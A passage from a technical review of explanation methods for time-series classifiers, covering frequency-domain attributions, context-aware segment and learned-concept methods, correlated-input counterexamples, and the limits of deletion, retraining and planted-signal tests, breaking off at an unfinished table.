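| Average level | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.8125 |
| One cycle in four steps | 1.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0.5 | −0.1875 |
| Two cycles in four steps | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −0.625 |

The attributions add up to the score of 2. The fastest wave lowers the score because it is negative at step 4, where the model's weight is largest. But the table no longer shows that the model gives more weight to recent readings. A frequency map would be just as unhelpful for a model that responds to a single spike, since a spike contains every frequency equally.

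Vielhaben and colleagues had already carried relevance scores into the frequency domain. In the notation above, their rule is

$$R_k = \sum_t c_k(t)\,\frac{R_t}{x_t}$$

The calculation needs only the finished relevance map, with no further pass through the classifier. The division fails when a reading is exactly zero, so the ratio is set to zero in that case. In the four-step example, this discards the gradient at step 2 and changes the three attributions to 2.4375, −0.0625 and −0.375, which still add up to 2. This could matter for hospital data, which contain many exact zeros if they have been standardised and their gaps filled with the mean.

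For signals whose frequencies change over time, Vielhaben and colleagues apply the transform to short overlapping windows to produce a map with time and frequency axes. In their example of a network that identifies a speaker's sex from raw voice recordings, relevance spreads fairly evenly over the loud parts in the time domain, but in the frequency domain it falls on a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 Hz, typical of female voices, and its multiples. *Explanation Space* (2024) reports a similar contrast for the sensor recordings in the FordA data set, where the map is confusing in the time domain but a few frequencies dominate in the frequency domain.

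### How strong the evidence for frequency maps is

The simplest test by Kechris and colleagues uses a hand-built convolutional network with one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above it. The frequency map marks only 1 Hz for a 1 Hz wave and only 4 Hz for a 4 Hz wave. This result was almost inevitable, because a frequency absent from the input is zero in both the input and the baseline, so it gets no attribution regardless of what the network does.

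For the same reason, a frequency map cannot separate the two temperature models on a pure 12-hour wave. It can if the patient's temperature also contains a 24-hour wave of the same height, so mixtures like this are the informative test. The rhythm model then gives the 12-hour wave 1 and the 24-hour wave 0, while the model that measures only size gives both waves 1.

Real recordings mix signals from several sources. Kechris and colleagues examined a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist, where arm movements add their own waves to the signal. In one recording, where the network's error was 0.9 beats per minute, the frequency map highlighted the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the error was 26.8 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A doctor or engineer could act on that difference, which a map of time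 steps would not show.

In a deletion test, removing the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps. This comparison favours frequencies because a pulse consists mostly of two waves, so 3% of the frequencies can hold most of the signal, while 3% of the time steps hold very little of it. Removing the waves with the largest amplitude, chosen without using the model, would be a better control.

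Their test on brain recordings has a fairer control. They separated 19 channels into 19 statistically independent sources, which isolates muscle activity from seizure activity, and explained a seizure detector in terms of these sources. Deleting the highest-ranked source changed the detector's seizure probability by 0.177, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

No single transform works best on every dataset. On Jang and colleagues' removal score, with removed values replaced by averages, the Fourier version beat TIMING on Wafer (0.772 to 0.674) but lost to it on PAM (0.207 to 0.463). A version using the cepstrum, which applies another transform to the logarithm of the spectrum, scored 1.183 on PAM but only 0.244 on Wafer. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a misleading map even when the map looks clean.

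### Segments that depend on context

Frequencies poorly describe a short event whose meaning depends on the rest of the series. A jump in heart rate can be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) builds on ShapeX, an earlier method that finds shapelets and gives each one a Shapley value. CoLaX adds a summary of the full series, which helps determine the candidate segments.

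It first trains an auxiliary network on the classification task. The network learns a small dictionary of short patterns and a representation of the series as a whole. If $A_{t,k}$ measures how well pattern $k$ matches the series around step $t$, CoLaX adjusts the match to

$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k} = w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1 + \alpha c_t)$$

The weight $w_k$ depends on the whole series, $c_t$ depends on the context at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second adjustment. Continuous stretches above a threshold become segments. CoLaX then computes the segments' Shapley values from the original classifier's outputs, filling hidden segments by linear interpolation. Each time step receives the largest absolute Shapley value among the segments that cover it.

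Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four artificial data sets with 800 steps per series. The class depends on how many times a pattern occurs or on its type. The table gives the average AUPRC over these sets and the AUPRC on heart recordings with labeled arrhythmias.

| Method | Artificial data | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.314 | 0.418 |
| TimeX++ | 0.410 | 0.660 |
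| ShapeX | 0.685 | 0.723 |
| CoLaX | 0.888 | 0.741 |

On the heart recordings, ShapeX had higher precision and recall averaged over thresholds, so the advantage there is small and depends on the measure, but it is large on the artificial data. Replacing the context-dependent weights with one fixed set lowered the average from 0.888 to 0.637, which supports the idea that context matters.

The ablation that removes the context branch is harder to interpret. It lowered AUPRC on one data set from 0.933 to 0.290, far below the 0.641 of ShapeX, which also has no context branch. Part of the drop must therefore come from breaking the design rather than from losing context.

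The choice of segments may also be unreliable. The classifier determines the scores, but the auxiliary network selects which segments to score, based on where it has learned that the data carry information. Any time step outside these candidate segments scores zero, so if the classifier relied on a recording fault that the auxiliary network did not select, CoLaX could miss it completely.

### Learned concepts

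Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, drop time steps as the unit of explanation. They train a sparse autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $E$ turns a series into a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the series from them. Each number measures how strongly one learned pattern, or concept, is present. The basic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|X - g(E(X))\|^2 + \eta\,\|E(X)\|_0$$

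The second term counts the active concepts, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for each. A concept is active only above its own learned threshold. The list of concepts is longer than the input. With two concepts per cell, an input of 28 features over 48 hours would give a list of 2,688 entries, of which only a few should be active for any one patient.

TimeSAE measures a concept's effect by changing the concept's value, decoding the result into a new series and running the original classifier on it. The effect is the average change in the classifier's output over the data. Another training loss encourages different changes to produce distinct outputs. The method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

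Oublal and colleagues prove that the estimated effects rank concepts in the right order if the approximation errors are small enough. For example, if two true effects are 0.30 and 0.25, the estimates keep the right order if each is off by less than 0.025. The condition is hard to check in practice because checking it requires comparing the decoded series with what an exact intervention on the concept would have produced.

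They report better results than existing explanation methods on eight data sets. They also introduce a data set of long jumpers' movements, in which experts marked phases such as take-off and landing and rated how well the athletes performed them. The experts' labels can be used to test whether a learned concept matches something a coach would recognise. The autoencoder alone doesn't guarantee such a match, since its first task is to rebuild the series, and a pattern that helps with rebuilding may be one the classifier ignores.

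### Two correlated steps and three models

Even when single steps are the right units, correlation between them makes their scores ambiguous. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* demonstrates this with forecasting models that receive two readings:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

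The paper sets two conditions for an attribution method. The method should give a score of zero to any input that adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known, and it should give identical attributions for two models that agree on all real data.

For the first two models, the second reading is a multiple of the first plus noise, $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$. The first reading should then have a score of zero under $f_1$ and a nonzero score under $f_2$. For $f_3$, there is no noise, so $x_2 = \delta x_1$ exactly. The bracket in $f_3$ is then zero and $f_3$ gives the same forecast as $f_1$ for every real series. By the second condition, the first reading should also score zero under $f_3$.

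Its gradient, however, is

$$\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial x_1} = -\gamma\delta$$

With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$ and the real input (2, 1), both models output 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (0, 1) for $f_1$ and (−0.5, 1.5) for $f_3$. The path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) stays on the line $x_2 = 0.5x_1$, so a more realistic path would not help. The attributions differ because the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ measures the effect of changing $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed, which never happens in these data.

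The published scores average the absolute value of the attribution over many series. If $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, its average absolute value is 0.80. Under $f_3$, the raw gradient should then score 0.25 and integrated gradients should score $0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20$. Both values match the table. ShapTime is another adaptation of Shapley values, and TS-MULE adapts LIME to time series.

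| Score of the first reading | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required answer | 0 | not 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Raw gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
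| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All the gradient methods fail only on $f_3$. FIT and WinIT fail only on $f_2$, and Dynamask barely passes it.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The results in the table are less damning than the paper's title suggests. A score of 0.01 counts as an error for TS-MULE under $f_1$ but as a success for Dynamask under $f_2$. The paper also argues that Shapley methods must assign importance to the first reading under $f_1$, because knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ and therefore the expected forecast. Yet KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both gave that reading a score of zero, presumably because the tested versions replace $x_1$ without adjusting $x_2$.

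The first condition also fails when each reading determines the other, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ adds information about the forecast once the other is known. Applied strictly, the condition would give both readings zero saliency, although the forecast varies with the series.

The case also requires $x_2$ to equal $\delta x_1$ exactly. If they differ even slightly, the two models disagree on real data, and the first reading then has a direct effect on $f_3$ by the paper's definition. Exact dependence does occur between repeated laboratory results, but only until a new measurement arrives.

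The paper is about global explanations, which describe a forecasting model's behaviour over a whole data set. It proposes replacing the usual grid with scores indexed by source feature, predicted feature and time, but leaves open how to compute scores that meet both conditions. For a classifier with one output, those scores would fill a grid of the same shape as an ordinary saliency map, so the proposal would change only how the scores are calculated.

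### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over $f_3$ is part of an older dispute, described by Chen and colleagues, about whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data. Shapley values that respect correlations are true to the data. For the input (2, 1), knowing either reading is enough to know the forecast, so these values split the credit equally between the two readings.

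| Attributions for input (2, 1) | $f_1$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values that break correlations, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Shapley values that respect correlations | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first row distinguishes two models that nobody could tell apart on real series. The second row gives half the credit under $f_1$ to a reading that isn't in the formula for $f_1$. Chen and colleagues found the same effect with body mass index.

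The argument for explaining the data is that a network's off-distribution behaviour may be an accident of training. Two networks could make the same prediction for every patient and still have different gradients, and a doctor who reads the saliency maps as medical evidence would see a difference with no bearing on any patient. In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) found in experiments that gradients do not necessarily identify the features that matter to a prediction.

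On the other side, $f_3$ does compute with $x_1$. If a faulty sensor raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second alone, the forecast of $f_3$ falls by 0.25 and that of $f_1$ stays the same, exactly as the gradient predicts. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* recommends a test of this kind for real data. If an explanation marks an input as having no direct effect, changing that input while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. An explanation that gives $x_1$ zero under $f_3$ would fail this test.

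Sensitivity to inputs outside the data distribution is therefore a valid finding for an engineer checking how a model will cope with broken sensors or a new hospital. Someone using the model to learn about a disease has good reason to want the same map for $f_1$ and $f_3$, but has to accept that the map may assign importance to readings the model never uses.

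## How saliency maps are tested, and where the tests fail

Most results so far come from planted-signal tests and deletion tests, which often rank the same methods differently. A planted signal marks where the data carry information, whereas deletion measures how one network's output changes when its inputs are altered. Each test can also give misleading results about what it is meant to measure, and several proposed fixes have introduced new problems.

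### When the model uses only part of the signal

A network can be accurate while using only a small part of a planted signal, as in the Middle Box data. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) adds that the network may also use information from outside the signal. In both cases, a faithful map can score badly. Suppose the signal fills 36 of 100 cells and the network reaches full accuracy using six of them. A map that gives those six cells equal scores and all others zero is perfectly faithful, but its AUPRC is a little over 0.5. A map that marks all 36 cells gets 1, although 30 of them have no effect on the output.

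They also object that a network can detect the constant shift in Ismail and colleagues' 2020 benchmark from an average, without learning anything about the order of the readings. Their own artificial data have six features and 500 time steps. Each feature carries a slow wave, and two randomly chosen features also carry a faster wave for 100 steps. The class depends on the sum of the two faster frequencies, as in Le Nguyen and Ifrim's sine-wave task. Some of the other features carry square waves as distractions. The network has to measure frequencies in two features and combine them, but it could still estimate a frequency from part of a wave. A hand-written model like Le Nguyen and Ifrim's removes that uncertainty, but it doesn't test the methods on a trained network.

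The way researchers calculate AUPRC can change the ranking of saliency methods. Many of Dynamask's saliency scores tie near 0 or 1, so its precision-recall curve has few points. Leung and colleagues joined these points with straight lines, as Crabbé and van der Schaar had done, which gave Dynamask an AUPRC of 0.278 on the State data. Without the straight lines, Dynamask's AUPRC falls to 0.038, while the other methods' figures barely change.

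The Spike data show how much this rule can inflate AUPRC. One cell in 240 is correct, so if the curve starts at a precision of 1, a map with the same score in every cell gets an AUPRC of about 0.502. Dynamask got 0.503 on Spike and 0.502 on Delayed Spike.

### Retraining after deletion

After deletion, the output may fall because the network lost evidence or because the input is off-distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduces remove and retrain (ROAR), a procedure meant to separate these two causes. ROAR deletes the highest-scored parts of every training and test example, trains a new network of the same design on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps are no longer off-distribution. The procedure requires a lot of computation because it trains five networks for every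 saliency method and level of deletion.

After retraining, a fall in accuracy means that the deleted inputs carried information that the remaining inputs could not replace. But the retrained network is not the one that the map explained. Suppose the original network used only the lactate result at hour 6, not a copy of it at hour 7. If hour 6 is deleted because a perfect map highlighted it, the new network can learn to use the copy, and its accuracy does not fall. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input has been deleted. Turbé and colleagues conclude that retraining describes the data set more than the original network, which seems right.

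The gaps can also reveal the class. If a saliency method highlights hour 45 for patients the network expects to die and hour 3 for the rest, the new network can classify every patient by where the gap is. Accuracy then stays high, so the map looks worthless. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage. According to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), leakage may also explain why ROAR ranks methods differently when experimenters delete the least important inputs first.

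The 2022 paper's alternative, ROAD, fills each gap by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and adding noise, which makes the gap hard to recognise. It needs no retraining and cuts the running time by 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as suitable only for images. Similar interpolation might work on a smooth sensor recording, but in hospital data, interpolating between the neighbours of a repeated laboratory result would restore the deleted value.

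*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the structure of the data influences ROAR results regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. It recommends reporting each map's total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores, alongside its ROAR score. For time series, this would help show whether a method scored better because it ranked the inputs well or because its maps were smoother.

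### Training the network for the test

Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing the network for deletion from the start. During training, they replace a random share of each batch, between 0 and 80%, with noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise comes in blocks of one to seven steps. After training, they use the same kind of noise to replace the inputs that a saliency method ranks highest, and measure the relative fall in the predicted class's probability:

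$$\tilde S = \frac{S_c(X) - S_c(\bar X)}{S_c(X)}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the altered series. If the classifier's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $\tilde S$ is 0.75. The test ranks only the cells with positive attributions and replaces growing shares of them, from 5% to 100%. The first metric, $A_{\text{top}}$, is the area under the curve of $\tilde S$ against the fraction of the whole series replaced. Because methods give positive attributions to different numbers of cells, each curve is extended to the right edge at its final height. This favours methods that achieve a large fall with few cells.

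The other metric also uses $A_{\text{bottom}}$, the area when they replace the lowest-ranked positive cells first:

$$F_1 = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

A good map has a large first area and a small second one. The printed formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5 instead of 1.

They tested six methods on their artificial data, engine recordings from the FordA data set, and 6,877 heart recordings. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$ for the artificial data and the heart recordings. The LSTM is bidirectional, and CNN stands for convolutional network.

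| Method | LSTM, artificial | CNN, artificial | Transformer, artificial | LSTM, heart | CNN, heart | Transformer, heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
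| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first everywhere except on the convolutional network for heart recordings, where DeepSHAP came first. It won on FordA with all three networks. It was also the slowest method, and the best faster alternatives were integrated gradients for the LSTM and DeepSHAP for the convolutional network. On the $F_1$ metric, DeepSHAP was best for the convolutional network on all three data sets.

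KernelSHAP did worse than random scores in four of the six columns, although it estimates the same Shapley values as the best-performing method. The gap must therefore come from how the two methods estimate those values. KernelSHAP probably had too few samples for thousands of cells.

The procedure used by Turbé and colleagues does not fully rule out a change in distribution as the cause of the fall, although they say it does. Training puts noise in random places, while the test puts it where the map marks inputs as important. If a map marks a whole 100-step wave, the test replaces the entire wave with noise, which the short random blocks used in training rarely do. The procedure also cannot test a network that a hospital already runs, unless its developers trained it with the same kind of noise. Training with noise may also lead a network to spread its reliance over more inputs.

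They also checked whether the size of an attribution is meaningful. If it is, replacing highlighted cells that hold half of the total positive attribution should cause half the fall that replacing all the positive cells causes. No method followed this rule, and they conclude that attributions are better read as a ranking.

However, even exact Shapley values can fail this check. In the capped four-step example, the values are (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5). Step 4 gets half of the total attribution, but replacing it with zero leaves the score at 1. The failure comes from redundancy in the model, so it doesn't show that the attributions are wrong.

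In one of their heart examples, a tested map revealed a possible weakness in a network. The networks had to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Shapley value sampling highlighted a compact part of the signal that cardiologists also use, almost all of it in one of the twelve leads. Cardiologists have other criteria that use different leads, but this network might fail if that lead were recorded poorly.

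### A good average can hide bad maps

A doctor looking at one patient needs to know how well the method works for that patient, and an average over thousands of recordings doesn't show this. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) replaced the 15% of inputs that DeepSHAP ranked highest in a version of the same artificial data. The average relative fall was 0.66, but the prediction collapsed for some series and hardly moved for others.

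They therefore measure the shape of the distribution of falls across series. If $\kappa_i$ is the average of the $i$-th power of each fall's distance from the mean, then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3$$

Wei and colleagues calculate the skewness and kurtosis of the falls at each level of deletion and combine them into two scores, alongside the average metrics. Negative skewness means most falls are large and a few are much smaller. High kurtosis means most falls lie close together.

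Kurtosis alone is a poor measure of quality. If the fall is 1 in nine series and 0 in the tenth, the excess kurtosis is 5.1. It is also 5.1 if the fall is 0 in nine series and 1 in the tenth, although the method then nearly always fails. In tests with added noise, KernelSHAP had the highest kurtosis on the convolutional network and the LSTM because its falls clustered around zero. Wei and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend checking the average first.

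Across 20 public data sets, DeepSHAP was the best and most consistent method for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling was best for bidirectional LSTMs and transformers. KernelSHAP had the worst average performance throughout. These rankings agree fairly well with those of Turbé and colleagues, but the two studies share authors, a test procedure and some data. The published scores run from 0 for the worst of the six methods to 1 for the best, so they don't show how good any method is in absolute terms.

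A small fall doesn't always mean a bad map. The network may have been far from its decision boundary, or the remaining inputs may still have supported the same prediction. To examine the first possibility, Wei and colleagues trained a transformer whose probabilities reflected each series' distance from the boundary. The falls became more consistent, but the ranking of the methods didn't change. Redundancy is harder to rule out, but one could compare each fall with the largest that any of the six methods produced on the same series.

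### How many readings to remove

Because neighbouring hospital readings repeat much of each other's information, Leung and colleagues compared three ways of masking an important observation:

- END is the original test, which holds the feature at its previous value until the stay ends.
- STD also holds the value, but stops once the real reading has moved more than one standard deviation from the first masked reading.
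- STD-BAL applies STD down the ranking until it has masked a fixed number of readings.

Over 48 hours, END masks 44 values for an observation at hour 5 but only 4 for one at hour 45, so it is biased towards methods that highlight early hours. STD reduces this bias, but the amount masked still differs between methods. STD-BAL masks the same amount for every method, but it removes less of any evidence that is spread over many hours.

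On the mortality task, switching from END to either of the other strategies changed how the gradient methods ranked against the methods that remove inputs. WinIT stayed first, but masking its top 50 observations with STD reduced AUROC by only 0.076, about a quarter less than with END. Leung and colleagues advise using several masking strategies. This is good advice because a ranking that holds under all three is less likely to reflect when the highlighted observations occur.

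### Opposite effects that cancel

Another flaw of removing many inputs at once is that opposite effects can cancel, as in TimeSHAP's merged blocks. If one reading raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both changes nothing, so both score as unimportant. Jang and colleagues point out that this favours maps whose highlighted readings all shift the prediction in the same direction, even if each has only a small effect.

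The removal score that they used to test TIMING avoids this by removing inputs one at a time. They call it cumulative prediction difference (CPD). A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts with the lowest-ranked inputs. Let $X_k^{\uparrow}$ be the series without its $k$ highest-ranked inputs, $X_k^{\downarrow}$ the series without its $k$ lowest-ranked inputs, and $F$ the vector of class probabilities. Then

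$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\|F(X_k^{\uparrow}) - F(X_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1, \qquad \text{CPP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\|F(X_k^{\downarrow}) - F(X_{k+1}^{\downarrow})\big\|_1$$

A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP. In an example where the probability starts at 0.6, removing the first reading lowers it to 0.3 and removing the second raises it back to 0.6. These changes add up to 0.6, but CPD is 1.2 because it also counts the opposite changes in the other class.

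The table compares the old kind of test with CPD on MIMIC-III mortality. The middle column gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after Jang and colleagues removed the top 10% of inputs together, so lower is better. The last column gives CPD for the top 50 inputs, replaced with zeros. Signed integrated gradients ranks inputs by attribution from most positive to most negative, while the unsigned version ranks them by the attribution's absolute size.

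| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

By the old test, signed integrated gradients ranks first and the unsigned version ranks behind ExtremalMask. Both versions use the same attributions, so sorting them differently is enough to change which method ranks first. By CPD, unsigned integrated gradients beats all three learned-mask methods by a wide margin. WinIT and FIT also score low, at 0.020 and 0.015.

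The CPP results support the same conclusion. Jang and colleagues found that the learned masks tended to give scores of zero to readings that counted against the prediction, so removing supposedly unimportant inputs still changed the output. Many cells in a learned mask may also have scores tied near 1, which would make the choice of the first 50 partly arbitrary, so a mask can select a good set of inputs but rank them poorly.

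### What CPD could reward wrongly

Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating between positive and negative inputs can inflate CPD. Suppose a score is 0.5 plus the contributions of four readings (+1, +1, −1 and −1), with the total limited to between 0 and 1.

| Order of removal | Score after each removal | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 |

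The same four readings get twice the total in the second order. Jang and colleagues say that nobody should use the signs to arrange the order, but sorting by absolute size can produce the alternation unintentionally. This alternation may have caused some of the difference between 0.342 and 0.248.

CPD also counts changes in the output that come from patterns the deletions create. Consider a model that adds up the absolute changes in heart rate from hour to hour, and a patient whose standardised heart rate is always 1. The output is zero. If a saliency map ranks hours 2, 4 and 6 highest, replacing them in turn with zeros creates a new dip each time and raises the output to 2, 4 and then 6. If a map ranks hours 2, 3 and 4 highest, the replacements create a single dip, and the output rises to 2 and stays there. CPD therefore scores the first map three times as high as the second, although the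 heart rate never changes in the original series.

The replacement value also affects the results. Integrated gradients and TIMING both compare the input with zero, so a test that replaces readings with zeros suits them. Replacing readings with averages instead lowers CPD for the top 50 inputs to 0.172 for integrated gradients and 0.177 for TIMING. When the top 10% are replaced with averages, TIMING and Gradient SHAP both score 0.250. TIMING's advantage over older gradient methods on the mortality task therefore depends partly on using zeros as replacements. The advantage of integrated gradients over ExtremalMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ is better supported, because it appears on all six real data sets with both kinds of replacement.

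The rival methods may also not have worked properly in this study. On the State data, ExtremalMask had a recall of 0.012, compared with 0.78 in Enguehard's study. A difference that large suggests a problem with the settings or the software.

CPD and planted signals can also rank methods differently. On Switch-Feature, TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 vs. 0.158), while ContraLSP had the higher precision (0.970 vs. 0.926) and recall (0.851 vs. 0.434). Jang and colleagues take this to mean that finding the planted signal made ContraLSP worse at explaining the model. They may be right, but CPD's flaws could produce the same pattern.

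### When the two tests favour different classes

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared deletion tests with planted-signal tests. They built eight artificial data sets of single-feature series, each 150 time steps long. Every series contains noise and one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four data sets the pattern is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 steps instead of 30).

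They trained two kinds of convolutional classifier, ResNet and InceptionTime, and applied the raw gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90% in every case but one. For the planted-signal score, they adjusted AUPRC so that random scores get 0 and a perfect map gets 1. For the deletion score, they replaced steps one at a time, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and averaged the gap between the two resulting probabilities:

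$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

The planted-signal score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while the deletion score was higher for class 0 in six. The table shows one of the clearest cases, a ResNet that distinguishes short sine waves from long ones, with zeros as the replacement values.

| Method | Planted signal, short | Planted signal, long | Deletion, short | Deletion, long |
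|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.262 | 0.358 | 0.677 | −0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.139 | 0.166 | 0.737 | −0.029 |
| Occlusion | 0.304 | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.019 |

Judged by deletion, all three methods work well for short waves and are useless for long ones, but the planted positions suggest that they work slightly better for long waves. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores over individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across the data sets, so a series that scored well on one test was hardly more likely to score well on the other.

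Baer and colleagues do not identify the cause. It may be that a two-class network has to choose a class even when it sees no signal. If this network then chooses "long", deleting evidence from a short series reverses the prediction, but deleting it from a long series does not, however well the map ranks the steps. This is plausible because Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that most classifiers are highly confident about a series of zeros.

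The planted-signal score is also biased here, because it penalizes maps that don't cover the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues suspect that the methods mark the edges of level shifts, and a network may well need only those edges. They also interpret differences in the planted-signal score between classes as real differences in how well the methods work, which assumes that the network uses the same share of the pattern in both classes. The experiments cover only simple series with a single feature, but anyone running a deletion test can at least report the score for each class separately.

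### Moving the signal

Another kind of test moves the evidence and checks whether the map highlights its new position. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) took series from five real data sets with one feature each and placed each series in a grid of random noise with four features and two-thirds more time steps. They put the real readings at the start, middle or end of the second feature, and trained the networks on all three versions.

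A consistent map should rank the real readings in the same order wherever they appear in the grid. Balestra and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured recall, the share of the real readings that are among the highest-ranked cells. The real readings fill 15% of the grid, so random scores should have a recall of about 0.15. The table shows the results of ablation on the Power Demand data.

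| Network | Consistency (τ) | Recall, series at start | Recall, series in middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.868 | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.247 | 0.454 | 0.320 |
| Transformer | −0.049 | 0.825 | 0.928 |

The most consistent maps were the worst at finding the real readings. Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM's scores were concentrated at the last time steps. If scores rise with time, the ranking within the real series is the same in every position, and τ is close to 1 even though the map is mostly noise. The transformer's maps found the right region but ranked the readings inside it differently each time, which may matter little if those readings were about equally important. The recall figures for the middle and end positions are identical for every network and data set, which looks like an error in the published table.

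A low τ can also be an accurate result. If a network treats late readings differently from early ones, its maps should change when the series shifts in time.

In a second experiment, Balestra and colleagues swapped the positions of the real feature and a noise feature, then trained new networks on the reordered data. The saliency maps often did not follow the real feature to its new position. But two networks can learn different weights even from identical data, and the researchers did not compare the new networks with one retrained on the original order. A cleaner test would swap the matching first-layer weights along with the features, without retraining. The network would then compute the same output, so any failure of the map to follow the swap would come from the saliency method.

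### Randomising the weights

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. Ismail and colleagues mention a check by Adebayo and colleagues that randomises the network's weights or the training labels and measures how much the map changes. Turbé and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that some maps look convincing to experts but do not depend on the model.

In the four-step example, a map that copied the size of each reading would be (4, 0, 1, 1) for any weights, so it would fail this check. Gradient times input passes because its map of the linear score depends on the weights. Changing the recurrent weight from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the map from (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) to about (2.9, 0, 0.9, 1), and the first reading now ranks highest.

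The result is harder to interpret for recurrent networks. If small random weights leave an LSTM's forget gates near 0.5, only about a thousandth of the gradient through the cell remains after ten steps, so an untrained LSTM also produces maps that favour the end of the series. A trained LSTM's map may look similar because both networks have the same architecture, even if the saliency method responds correctly to the weights. The comparison would still be useful for results like the LSTM's high consistency above, because a similar τ from an untrained network would show that the consistency did not depend on training.

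Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a badly wrong map can also change when the weights change. The table lists the limits of each test.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it cannot establish |
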